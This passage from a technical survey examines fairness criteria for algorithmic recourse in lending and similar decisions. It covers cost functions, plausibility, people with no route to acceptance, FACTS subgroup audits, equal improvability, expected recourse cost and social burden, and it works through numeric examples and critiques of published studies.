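| Percentiles of everyone's income | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviations of own group's income | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Percentiles of own group's income | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Measuring raises as a percentage of income would widen the gap between the groups. If the average income is $50,000, the person at the 25th percentile of group 1 needs a raise of about 15%, while the person at the same percentile of group 0 needs 37%.

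Using each group's own standard deviation amounts to assuming that people in group 0 find it twice as easy to earn another $1,000. That could be true if they work on commission, since their incomes might swing by $20,000 from year to year and a good year would be enough to get a card. But the same bell curve could describe a group in which some people inherit good jobs, others are stuck in bad ones, and nobody's income changes much. The rejected members of that group may have no way to get a $16,000 raise. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases with data from a single year and would need records that follow the same people over time.

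Without such evidence, a fairness judgement should use one scale for everyone. The card company sets its cut-off in dollars, and applicants have to earn dollars to reach it. A scale that adjusts to each group's spread would hide the kind of difference the example was meant to show, whatever its cause.

### Asking people what is hard

Another way to get a cost function is to ask people. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) points out that even experts struggle to put a number on the difficulty of changing a feature, but can easily say that it is harder to raise one's income than to open another bank account. Its method asks them to compare features in pairs and then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature a difficulty β and assumes that

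P(people judge i harder than j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If 90% of experts think that income is harder to change than the number of accounts, the two difficulties differ by log 9, or about 2.2. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) suggests asking people to compare whole sets of changes instead, because they may not be able to meaningfully compare every pair of features.

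Both methods produce a single cost function for everyone. Beretta objects that how hard it is to change jobs depends on local employers, transport and whether someone has relatives to care for, none of which the lender records. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) mentions that foreign students find it harder to get credit than local residents do.

*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) tested advice that allows for such differences. Annotators read descriptions of 100 simulated people, including their preferences, and said which advice they would take in each person's place. They chose the new method's advice in 57% of cases and Ustun and his co-authors' advice in 25%, and had no preference in the rest. This is evidence that the new advice fitted the stated preferences, but nobody had to carry it out.

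Personal costs are more useful for advising applicants than for comparing groups. If applicants rate the difficulty of each change from 1 to 5, one person's 4 may be another's 2, and a group used to hardship might rate the same changes as less difficult.

### Whether people judge effort by its history

The cost of recourse leaves out past effort, but Nguyen and colleagues found that people judging fairness care more about how a feature has changed than about its total. They recruited 149 Americans with bachelor's degrees and randomly assigned them to judge either defendants' arrests or households' incomes. Participants saw charts of yearly figures, mostly from real records, for a reference case and four others. The trend and the four-year total could each be similar to the reference case's or different, and the four cases covered every combination.

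Participants rated how much each case differed from the reference in trend, in total and overall. They also set risk scores they considered fair, for violent crime in one condition and missed credit card payments in the other. The table shows the correlations between these judgements.

| | Arrests: trend | Arrests: total | Income: trend | Income: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
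| Difference in fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When participants explained their risk scores, about 42% of the explanations mentioned only the trend, while 21% in the arrests condition and 16% in the income condition mentioned only the total.

Participants may not have been judging effort. Someone whose income is rising is also more likely to pay next month's bill, so a person who cared only about prediction would look at the trend too. The charts may also have made the trend easier to notice, since anyone can see a line going up but has to add four numbers to get the total.

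The researchers' measure of effort includes a factor for disadvantage that their experiment did not test. The measure multiplies a score for the trend by this factor, for which they use the childhood poverty rate of the person's race. The rate is 39% for Black Americans and 13% for white Americans, so the same growth in income counts as three times as much effort for a Black household as for a white one. The researchers call race an imperfect proxy.

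An applicant's history could also help to estimate their cost of recourse. Someone whose income has risen by $5,000 a year will probably find it easier to add another $6,000 than someone whose income has never changed. But a lender that used history this way could justify asking more of the applicant who had made progress, whereas giving credit for past effort would mean asking less of that applicant.

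### Groups that the model does not record

Yetukuri, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *Providing Fair Recourse over Plausible Groups*, consider a bank that tells a single parent to work 40 hours a week instead of 32. The model knows the applicant's hours but not who looks after the children, and a second job done from home might be more realistic. The researchers assume that people can more easily become like approved people who share their circumstances. They measure how believable a recommendation is, which they call its plausibility, in three steps:

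1. Take the approved members of the person's group and sort them into clusters of similar profiles.
2. Give each cluster a coverage, which is its share of the group's approved members.
3. Divide each cluster's coverage by its distance from the recommended profile, and keep the highest result.

Suppose one cluster holds 25% of a group's approved members and another holds 75%. A recommended profile at a distance of 0.25 from the small cluster and 0.75 from the large one has a plausibility of 1. If the distances are swapped, its plausibility is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

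The paper's training method looks for the most accurate classifier whose average plausibility differs between groups by no more than a set tolerance. The abstract describes this as equalising the cost of recourse, but the constraint is on plausibility. During training, the method replaces plausibility with the average distance between a group's denied and approved members in the training data. If "denied" refers to the labels in that data, as the notation implies, this distance is fixed before training starts, so limiting it seems unlikely to move the decision boundary.

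Yetukuri and colleagues tested the method on the Adult records with a neural network and logistic regression. Accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.6 percentage points for the neural network and falling by 0.6 for logistic regression. They report that plausibility and cost became more equal between men and women. They also ran five search methods on each model. In seven of the ten cases, the recommended profiles moved further from people's current ones, by up to 22%. Three of the search methods broke two to five constraints per recommendation, which meant that much of the advice was not feasible for anyone.

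The experiment grouped people by sex, which the Adult records include, and not by a characteristic such as single parenthood. The method requires knowing who belongs to a group, because it clusters the group's approved members. It could be useful to a lender that records a characteristic but keeps it out of its model. Even then, following the example of approved members might steer women towards the jobs that approved women already have.

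### Limits that differ from person to person

Single parents differ from one another too. Budde and colleagues propose asking each applicant, before computing any advice, which features they cannot change (hard constraints) and how hard it would be to change the others (soft constraints).

They tested the effect of hard constraints on simulated loan applicants who could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An exact search using the true causal equations looked for routes to approval that did not lead to a less common kind of profile. It found one for 96% of rejected people who could change all four features, 80% of those who could change three, 54% of those who could change two and 22% of those who could change only one.

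Soft constraints had a milder effect, but they don't replace asking applicants what they cannot change. When simulated applicants ranked all four features by difficulty, the exact search still recommended that between 39% and 49% of them change the feature they had ranked hardest. That advice would have been useless to an applicant who could not change that feature at all.

The researchers then tested whether such limits could make recourse unfair. They gave each simulated applicant a race at random, with no effect on any other feature, and let everyone change only two features. People with a favourable profile could usually change their income and savings, while the rest could usually change their loan's size and length. In one version, 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people had the favourable profile, which created gaps between the races in the cost and plausibility of recommendations.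 Women already faced costlier recommendations than men because gender affected their other features. Non-white women fared especially badly because they faced both disadvantages.

The researchers built this result into the simulation, since race could matter only through the profiles. It shows that an audit can miss a gap by assuming that everyone can change the same things. It is not evidence of how large any real gap is, because estimating that would require data on what people of different races can actually change.

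### People with no route

Sometimes a rejected person can do nothing to be accepted. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give the example of a lender with records of 150 people and two facts about each: whether they have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Once either is true, it stays true. The most accurate rule rejects only the 42 people for whom both are true. None of them can ever get a loan from this lender, so it would never find out that 15 would repay.

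Kothari and colleagues detected such cases by listing every profile a person could reach and checking whether the model would approve any of them. They included only limits that apply to everybody. For example, a person who gains two more years of account history also gets two years older. The table gives the percentage of rejected people who had no route under three kinds of model. Two of these, XGBoost and random forests, combine many decision trees.

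| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have given more people a route by choosing XGBoost. Personal limits, such as those Budde and colleagues simulated, could only raise the percentages of people with no route.

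Search tools often fail to detect that someone has no route. For the XGBoost model on the home equity data, a popular tool called DiCE recommended impossible changes to 42% of rejected people. It found nothing for another 43%, about half of whom did have a route. The method from Ustun and his co-authors cannot handle limits that link several features. When Kothari and colleagues used it with only simple limits, about 99% of people rejected by logistic regression appeared to have a route.

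Audits that find a route for every rejected person are open to doubt. Cavus and Yardimci used versions of the same three datasets and found a recommendation for every rejected person they sampled, but the only feature they describe holding fixed is the protected attribute. Some of their recommendations may therefore have been impossible to follow.

Listing every reachable profile works only when features have a limited number of values. For features such as income, *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) randomly samples the changes open to a person. If the model would refuse the person after each of 299 sampled changes, an auditor can conclude, with a 5% risk of being wrong, that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would work, though a few might. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) looks for whole regions of profiles with no route to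 acceptance, which would let a lender find them before anyone in such a region applies.

Ustun and his co-authors prove that a linear classifier always leaves rejected people a route to acceptance if it uses only features they can change and does not reject everyone. But the route may be very long, and the lender may lose useful information by excluding features people cannot change.

### Averages and the people they leave out

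People with no route have no defined cost of recourse, which is a problem for any criterion that averages costs. Suppose each of two groups has 100 rejected members. Everyone in group 1 could get approved by paying off $3,000 of debt. In group 0, 60 people need to pay off $2,500 and the other 40 have no route. If the average leaves out those 40, group 0 appears better off, at $2,500 against $3,000. A lender could also lower a group's average by taking away the routes of the people furthest from approval.

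Simulations by Budde and colleagues show a similar effect. As the number of changeable features fell from four to one, the share of people with a route to acceptance dropped from 96% to 22%. The average cost rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, because the average included only people who still had a route.

Giving the 40 people an invented cost does not help much, because the size of the gap between the groups would depend mostly on the number chosen. At $3,750 each, the groups' averages would be equal. At $10,000, group 0's average would be $5,500, and at $100,000 it would be $41,500. An infinite cost would make a group's average infinite if even one member was stuck, so a group with one such person would look no better than a group with 40.

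It is better to report the share of rejected people who have no route, here 40% in one group and none in the other, and then compare costs among the rest, as Raimondi and colleagues did in their comparison of similar people. The share does not depend on a cost function, and neither do some criteria that compare the options open to each group. But the share does depend on what the auditor thinks people can change, which others may dispute. Cheon and colleagues suggest repeating the test under each proposed set of limits on change. Someone who has no route under any of them has no route whichever set is right.

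## Comparing the options open to each group

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, 2023) defines several fairness criteria based on how many rejected people could gain acceptance. Its auditing framework, FACTS, measures what an action would do for a group, such as how many of its rejected members would get a loan if they all earned $5,000 more. Two of the criteria ignore how difficult an action is, and the others account for difficulty in different ways.

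### What an action achieves

The effectiveness of an action a in a group G of rejected people is the share of them whom the classifier would accept if they all took it:

eff(a, G) = (number of people in G with h(a(x)) = +1) / (number of people in G)

Here a(x) is the profile of person x after the action. If 100 rejected people all earned $5,000 more and the lender then approved 30 of them, the effectiveness would be 0.3.

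Two measures summarize how well a set of actions works. Micro-effectiveness is the share of people for whom at least one action works, since each person can choose their own. Macro-effectiveness is the share for whom the best single action works, since everyone must take the same one. Suppose a raise would get six out of ten rejected people approved and paying off debt would get the other four approved. Micro-effectiveness is then 100% and macro-effectiveness is 60%.

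The macro version suits an organisation that is choosing one programme for everybody and paying for it. Kavouras and colleagues imagine a company that decides promotions by how quickly employees work and how valuable their contracts are. In one set of rejected employees, those of one race mostly need bigger contracts and those of another mostly need to work faster. A training course in working faster would get two-thirds of the second group promoted and nobody in the first. Comparing average effort would not reveal this difference, because both groups need the same amount of effort.

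### Six definitions of fair recourse

Let F(c) be the share of a group's rejected members who could be accepted by taking actions that cost no more than c. Kavouras and colleagues define six criteria, each requiring some quantity to be equal in two groups.

| Criterion | What must match | Uses costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The share for whom some action works (micro) or the best single action works (macro) | No |
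| Equal choice for recourse | The number of actions that each work for at least a share φ of the group | No |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | F(c) at one chosen budget c | Yes |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | The lowest budget at which F(c) reaches φ | Yes |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | F(c) at every budget | Yes |
| Equal (conditional) mean recourse | The average cost among people who have a route | Yes |

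The last criterion is the familiar average cost, taken only over people who have a route. It can give a different result from the others even when everyone has a route. In another version of the promotion example, the company rejected five employees of each race. Costs that fit the published figures are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for race 0, and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 for race 1. The average is 2 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1, so race 1 appears worse off. The table shows the share of each race that could get promoted at different budgets.

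| Budget | Race 0 | Race 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Race 0 is worse off with a budget of 2, and race 1 is worse off with a budget of 3. The result under equal cost of effectiveness also depends on the share of each race to be promoted. Getting 60% promoted takes a budget of 2 for race 0 and 1 for race 1, but getting everyone promoted takes 3 for race 0 and 6 for race 1.

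An auditor who thinks that nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2 should use a budget of 2, because people facing costs of 3 and 6 are then equally unable to gain acceptance. An auditor with no reason to choose a particular budget can use the trade-off criterion, which takes the largest gap between the groups at any budget, here 20 percentage points. This shows that the groups differ but not which one is worse off.

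Some gap will almost always appear by chance, so Kavouras and colleagues count the groups as equal if the largest gap is below

√(−ln(α/2) × (n₀ + n₁) / (2n₀n₁))

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups and α is the significance level. With α = 0.05, the limit is 0.86 for five people in each group and 0.19 for 100 in each. The same 20-point gap would therefore count as fair in the small company and unfair in a larger one.

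### Searching for subgroups

A gap may affect only some members of a group, such as women in clerical jobs. FACTS searches for these cases in four steps:

1. Find every combination of feature values, such as "married and working full time", that describes at least 1% of the rejected people in each protected group.
2. Collect common combinations of values among accepted people and treat them as possible actions.
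3. For each subgroup, try the actions that change features in its description, and measure their effectiveness separately for, say, men and women.
4. Score each subgroup on every criterion and rank the subgroups from most to least unfair.

Kavouras and colleagues ran the search on a logistic regression model trained to predict high incomes from the Adult census records. The model rejected 10,205 people in the test data, and the search covered more than 12,000 overlapping subgroups. The table shows, for three of these subgroups, which sex was disadvantaged and by how much.

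| Criterion | Never-married white people aged 41–50 | White, married, full-time clerical workers in private firms | Sales workers aged 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | Men, by 11 points | Women, by 0.04 points | Women, by 32 points |
| Equal choice, φ = 0.7 | Men, by 1 action | Women, by 6 actions | Fair |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, φ = 0.3 | Fair | Fair | Women, no route |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, φ = 0.7 | Men, no route | Women, by 2 units | Fair |
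| Conditional mean cost | Fair | Women, by 0.35 units | Fair |

Here "no route" means no available action worked for a large enough share of that sex. Each subgroup ranked as the most unfair under at least one criterion and as fair under another.

The finding about never-married people depends on the threshold. Getting married would have led the model to accept 70.5% of the women, just over the required 70%, but no action reached 70% for the men. At a threshold of 71%, the gap would disappear. The subgroup also had only about 140 people, so an 11-point difference could easily be due to chance, especially in a search through thousands of subgroups.

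Among the clerical workers, men had eight actions that worked for at least 70% of them and women had two. But seven of the men's actions worked for exactly 70%, and both of the women's worked for 74.5%. Raising the threshold to 71% would leave men with one action and women with two, so men would become the disadvantaged sex.

The result for sales workers is more convincing. Becoming a manager would have got 40% of the men accepted but only 7% of the women. The conditional mean, which leaves out people with no route to acceptance, showed no gap. This is probably because everyone with a route could take it by changing jobs, which the cost function treats as equally hard for everybody.

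Which group is worse off can also change with the budget. In data behind a Chicago police risk score, one subgroup was people with a gang affiliation and two drug arrests. Within it, white people were worse off by 14 points with a budget of 1 and by 4 points with a budget of 2, but Black people were worse off by 15 points with a budget of 10. White people were also worse off by the conditional mean.

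Among the Adult subgroups in the most unfair tenth, 1,040 were unfair to women and 39 to men as measured by equal effectiveness, compared with 565 and 540 as measured by the conditional mean. An auditor using only the conditional mean would conclude that the model treated the sexes about equally overall.

Kavouras and colleagues recommend running the search with many criteria and settings, and publishing the settings. This is sensible, but a lender that sees all the results could emphasise whichever looks best. It would be safer to choose the main criterion and its thresholds before the audit, and to use new data to check the subgroups with the most unfair results.

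### What counts as an option

If a criterion ignores how hard each action is, whoever lists the actions has to judge what people can do. FACTS excludes some impossible changes, such as getting younger, but its lists include getting married, growing older and having fewer past arrests. Among childless homeowners aged 55 to 64 in advertising data, men had ten sufficiently effective actions and women had six. All six of the women's actions involved becoming a parent and no longer owning a home, and some just added a change of religion or income, so it makes little sense to count them as six choices.

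The search can also miss realistic options. It changes only the features that describe a subgroup, so it did not check whether the sales workers could be accepted by getting more education. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) addresses feasibility more directly, with a graph-based audit that models real-world limits on change.

### The chance of acceptance after a bounded effort

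Equal improvability applies the idea of a budget to all the rejected members of each group. *Equal Improvability* (2022) considers a classifier that gives each profile a score f(x) and accepts scores of 0.5 or more. For a budget δ, it requires

P(max f(x + Δx) ≥ 0.5 | f(x) < 0.5, group z)

to be the same for every group z. The maximum covers all changes Δx whose size is no more than δ. In other words, if all rejected people made the best use of the same limited effort, the same share of each group should gain acceptance.

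Only changes to improvable features count, meaning features such as salary that people can change and that affect whether they qualify. This excludes manipulable features, such as marital status in school admissions, which people can change without becoming better qualified. Under this rule, "get married" would not have been an option for the people in the Adult data.

The credit card company fails this test, but the size of the gap depends on the budget. With the earlier $10,000 raise, 68% of rejected applicants in group 1 and 38% in group 0 could get a card. The shares are 8% and 4% with $1,000, and nearly 100% and 95% with $40,000. The gap is largest, at 32 points, with a raise of about $13,600. A company free to choose its own budget could make the gap look small, so the choice should be justified, for example by how much people's incomes typically rise in a year.

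Unlike an average, equal improvability is not sensitive to outliers. In the promotion example, raising the highest cost from 6 to 600 would greatly change the average but not the share who could succeed with a budget of 2. The drawback is that a lender could make acceptance much harder for people already beyond the budget without affecting the result.

The criterion has an exact relationship with demographic parity. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* proposed a similar measure, called bounded effort, which counts the people who could newly gain acceptance as a share of the whole group instead of its rejected members. The two measures differ by a factor:

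bounded effort = improvability × rejection rate

The lender in the first section refuses 48 of 100 applicants in one group and 69 of 100 in the other. If a third of the refused applicants in each group could gain approval within the budget, equal improvability would hold, but bounded effort would not, because that would be 16 of 100 applicants in one group and 23 of 100 in the other. *Equal Improvability* proves that a classifier satisfying any two of equal improvability, bounded effort and demographic parity must also satisfy the third, provided that each group has some rejected members and that some rejected people can succeed within the budget. Under those conditions, a lender with unequal approval rates must choose between equal improvability and bounded effort. Equal improvability is the better choice if the concern is what happens to rejected people, because bounded effort would require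 a smaller share of them to have a manageable route to approval in the group with more refusals.

The paper's methods enforce equal improvability by penalizing the gap between groups while training the classifier. An inner calculation finds the best effort each rejected person could make, and an outer calculation adjusts the classifier.

### Changing the advice and keeping the classifier

Retraining a classifier can be expensive, and the people who want fairer recourse may not control it. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, therefore change the recommendations instead. Their method first computes ordinary recommendations for two groups and identifies the group whose recommendations cost more on average. For each new applicant, it draws a cost z at random from that group and solves

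minimise d(x, x′) + C₀ × (penalty for missing the desired decision) + C₁ × max(z − d(x, x′), 0)

The last term penalises recommendations whose distance is *below* z. The accompanying text describes it as a penalty for distances above z, but the results fit the formula.

The method narrows the gap mostly by recommending changes that take more effort, even for the group that was already worse off. Suppose half of that group needs 1 unit of effort and half needs 3. If the method draws a random effort level z for each person and raises anyone below it to z, the group's average effort rises from 2 to 2.5. The method may also give different advice to two applicants with identical profiles.

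Artelt and Hammer tested three kinds of classifier on three datasets. The median size of the change required by the closest recommendations rose for both groups in all nine cases. With logistic regression on a crime dataset, the medians rose from 1.75 and 1.20 to 2.06 and 1.91, which cut the gap from 0.55 to 0.15. On credit card data, the groups' medians were almost equal to begin with, but both still rose by about 70%, from 0.96 and 0.97 to 1.62 and 1.65.

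They also tried recommending only profiles that appeared in the training data. In one case on the crime data, the median distance for the worse-off group fell from 74.4 to 58.9, while the other group's barely changed. Limiting the search this way cannot bring the nearest approved profile closer, so either the ordinary search had missed closer profiles or some of the new recommendations would not have led to approval.

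The experiments provide little evidence about rejected applicants. Artelt and Hammer computed recommendations for everyone the classifier had judged correctly. This included people with favourable decisions, whose "recommendations" would lead to unfavourable ones. The gaps were largest in the crime data, which describe communities rather than individuals.

### When no recommendation can help

Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, argue that changing the advice given to rejected people is not enough. If a classifier relies mainly on features people cannot change, such as their postcode at birth, no recommendation tool can find them a route to acceptance. Boxer and Neill therefore retrain the classifier, penalising it for prediction errors, for difficult or missing routes, and for leaving people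 worse off than their counterfactual twins.

They tested small neural networks in three settings. In simulated mortgage lending, 65% of rejected people had a route to acceptance under a network trained only for accuracy, compared with 99.9% under their method. With law school data, the share rose from 77% to 100%, and the gap in access between Black and white students fell from 51 percentage points to zero. The average effort required also fell by about a third or more in every setting.

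The effect on accuracy is less clear. Balanced error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, and a coin toss scores 0.5. On the mortgage data, the method's balanced error was 0.511, against 0.514 for the network trained for accuracy. Neither predicted better than a coin toss, so there was no accuracy to lose. Balanced error rose from 0.408 to 0.429 on German credit records and from 0.414 to 0.450 on the law school data, a moderate loss for models that were already weak.

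### Learning a shared set of actions

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, return to fixed classifiers and use the FACTS criteria to generate advice. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The program builds up to five actions for everyone to share, changing one feature of one action at a time. Its reward rises with the share of people for whom some action works, and falls with the gap between the groups and the distance people have to move. They tested four versions:

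- Individual: each person takes the nearest action that works, and similar shares of both groups must succeed.
- Group effectiveness: a single action must work for at least 75% of each group.
- Group choice: both groups must have the same number of actions that work for more than 60% of people.
- Combined: the individual and group choice requirements apply together.

The "individual" version lets people choose for themselves, but it still compares the success rates of groups. It does not check whether two similar people get similar advice.

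The researchers tested all four on the Adult data, the Chicago police data and a set of Alzheimer's patients' records. With one set of actions for everyone, at least 92% of each group succeeded on the Adult and police data. On the Alzheimer's data, 87% of one group and 83% of the other succeeded under the individual version, but only about 61% of each did under group choice. The two groups' success rates never differed by more than 6 percentage points.

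To measure how much these constraints worsened the advice, they compared it with advice from three ordinary search tools. The table gives two measures, averaged over the two groups. The first is distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second is how unusual the recommended profile is, measured by a neural network's error in reconstructing it. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Alzheimer's | Adult | Police data |
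|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.21 / 0.82 | 0.07 / 0.43 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| Group effectiveness | 0.21 / 0.83 | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Group choice | 0.22 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.08 |
| Combined | 0.21 / 0.82 | 0.08 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.29 |
| NiCE | 0.41 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.59 | 0.08 / 1.34 |
| DiCE | 0.37 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.22 / 1.83 |
| Prototype search | 0.19 / 0.85 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.04 / 0.99 |

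Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints need not make advice much worse. On the Alzheimer's and Adult data, the fair methods' advice was usually closer to people's own profiles than the ordinary tools' advice, and slightly more realistic. On the police data, the fair methods' advice was much more realistic, but the combined version's advice was more than three times as far from people's profiles as NiCE's and more than twice as far as the individual version's.

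The comparison does not isolate how much is lost by requiring fairness, because the fair methods also use a different search and the ordinary tools may have been able to change different features. A better test would run the same reinforcement learning without the fairness terms. Some of the recommended changes also make little sense as advice. On the Alzheimer's data, the actions raise people's scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, but these scores measure the disease, and a patient cannot choose to raise them.

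### Equal advice and unequal effort

These success rates assume that people follow the advice, so they can be equal even when one group is less able to follow it. Suppose a lender recommends a $10,000 raise that would get 60% of the rejected people in each group approved. If half of the rejected people in group 1 but only a fifth of those in group 0 were able to get the raise, and they were no closer to approval than the rest, 30% of those rejected in group 1 and 12% in group 0 would end up with a loan.

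Advising the group with the easier route to take a harder one, an approach that Gupta and colleagues rejected, does not make the other group's route any easier. Better advice helps when the advice itself causes the gap. If a search tool finds a $3,000 route for members of one group but overlooks equally easy routes for members of the other, correcting it helps the second group without harming the first. Clear advice also helps people more if they cannot pay a financial adviser. In both cases the remedy is to show everyone the easiest route they can actually take, without giving anyone worse advice.

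Equal advice can also hide an unfair classifier, which is called fairwashing. To guard against this, Ezzeddine and colleagues first train their classifiers to meet predictive fairness criteria, keeping the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds below 10 points. But those criteria do not limit gaps in recourse, so anyone who equalises the advice should also report how hard the easiest route was for each group before the adjustment.

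## Counting who is rejected and who is rejected wrongly

The average effort that rejected people need does not depend on how many people are rejected. Suppose a system accepts 90% of one group and 50% of another, and rejected people in both groups need 4 units of effort on average. This is fair under the criterion of Gupta and colleagues because the averages are equal. But 10 of every 100 people in the first group have to make the effort, compared with 50 of every 100 in the second.

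Barrainkua and colleagues object to the usual criteria for this reason. They also object that the criteria don't distinguish people the system rejected by mistake from everyone else it rejected, and that a lender can meet the criteria by making one group worse off.

### Expected recourse cost

Their first remedy is to multiply the average cost among a group's rejected members by the share of the group that the system rejects:

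C(s) = E[cost | group s, rejected] × (1 − acceptance rate of group s)

In the example, this expected recourse cost is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the first group and 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for the second. Averaging the cost over everyone in each group, with zero for those accepted at once, gives the same result.

Gupta and colleagues' training formula, which divides by the size of the whole group, gives the same quantity. The $630 gap it produced for the lender in the first section was an error under Gupta and colleagues' definition, but Barrainkua and colleagues intend to count it.

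The new measure also stops a lender from looking better by rejecting more people. In the earlier example, rejecting 11 more people cuts a group's average shortfall from $6,000 to about $5,200 but raises its expected recourse cost from $4,140 to $4,195.

However, an expected cost of 2.0 could mean that half a group needs 4 units of effort or that one person in twenty needs 40, so an auditor should report the share rejected and the effort each rejected person needs, as well as their product. The measure also penalises correct refusals. Suppose a lender with perfect foresight would refuse 40 of 100 people in group 0 and 70 of 100 in group 1. If each needed to pay off $3,000, the expected costs would be $1,200 and $2,100. Hardt and his co-authors objected to demographic parity because such a lender would violate it, and the same objection applies to requiring equal expected costs.

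### Social burden

Social burden avoids this objection by counting only people who deserve to be accepted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, defined it as the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could gain acceptance. Barrainkua and colleagues write it as a product:

B(s) = E[cost | group s, qualified, rejected] × (1 − true positive rate of group s)

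The second factor is the share of the group's qualified people whom the system rejects. Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, had already combined this share with the distance to the nearest accepted profile in a single score for each group. Sharma and colleagues use the word "burden" differently, for the average distance over everyone rejected. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, link averaging over everyone rejected to demographic parity, and averaging over the wrongly rejected to error-based criteria such as equal opportunity.

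Milli and colleagues studied strategic classification, in which people change their features to suit a published rule and the institution tightens the rule in response. They assumed that these changes do not make anyone better qualified, as when people open extra credit lines only to raise their credit scores. Under that assumption, they proved that tightening the rule to make it more accurate must increase social burden, because qualified people have to meet the stricter rule too. They left unqualified people out of this measure because a loan can harm someone who will default on it, so making it easier to get may not be a benefit. Barrainkua and colleagues add an argument about responsibility, that a qualified person whom a system refuses has to make up for the system's mistake.

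The reason for leaving out unqualified people is weaker when recourse can make them qualified. An applicant who pays off debt may become able to repay a loan, and then it matters how much debt the lender required them to pay off. Social burden ignores this because it counts only people who are already qualified. The credit card company never makes a mistake, so its social burden is zero in both groups, although rejected people are $16,000 short on average in one group and $8,000 short in the other. Its expected recourse costs, about $8,000 and $4,000, show the gap. Social burden measures only the burden that a system's mistakes put on people, so it cannot be used to object to a system that predicts perfectly but demands more of one group.

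Social burden is also harder to measure, because a lender seldom finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Why equal opportunity does not equalise burden

Written out in full, the social burden of group s is

B(s) = (1 − TPR(s)) × Σ costₛ(x) × P(x | group s, qualified, rejected)

where TPR is the true positive rate and the sum covers every profile x. Three parts of this formula depend on the group: the true positive rate, the cost of a given change, and the mix of profiles among the qualified people whom the system rejects. A difference in any of them can create a gap. The table starts with a group in which the lender refuses 20% of qualified people and each needs $3,000 worth of effort, and then changes one part at a time.

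| What is different | Qualified people refused | Effort for each | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $3,000 | $600 |
| The lender refuses twice as many qualified people | 40% | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| The same changes are twice as hard | 20% | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| The people refused are twice as far from approval | 20% | $6,000 | $1,200 |

Each difference doubles the burden, but they call for different responses. For example, Barrainkua and colleagues describe an algorithm that tells all rejected students to retake a standardised test. This is harder for students who cannot afford tutoring or several attempts, so a school could help by paying for both, without changing its admissions rule.

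Equal opportunity requires the true positive rates to match, so it removes only one of the three causes. The lender in the first section satisfies it by refusing 20% of the people who would repay in each group, which is 12 of 60 in group 0 and 6 of 30 in group 1. If the 12 are each $1,000 short and the 6 are each $4,000 short, the social burdens are $200 and $800. Equal burdens do not guarantee equal opportunity either, since refusing 10% of qualified people, each $6,000 short, gives the same burden as refusing 20%, each $3,000 short. Expected recourse cost depends on acceptance rates in the same way that social burden depends on true positive rates, so demographic parity does not equalise it.

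Milli and colleagues examined what happens when one group's qualified people have lower scores than another's. Suppose each point of credit score takes the same effort to gain. If a lender raises its cut-off by one point, everyone below it needs one more point. If half of one group's qualified people and a fifth of another's are below the cut-off, the first group's average burden rises by 0.5 points and the second's by 0.2, so stricter lending widens the gap. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in the American credit scores that Hardt and his co-authors had used, because black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They also proved that when two groups' qualified people have identical features but one group finds every change harder, that group has a higher burden, and the gap never shrinks as the cut-off rises.

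Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, tested whether equal acceptance rates would close such gaps. For a single feature with a constant cost per unit, they showed that when acceptance rates are equal,

gap = rejection rate × (average shortfall in group 0 − average shortfall in group 1)

For the credit card company, this is 0.5 × ($16,000 − $8,000) = $4,000. Their average covers everyone in the group, so in this report's terms the $4,000 is a gap in expected recourse cost.

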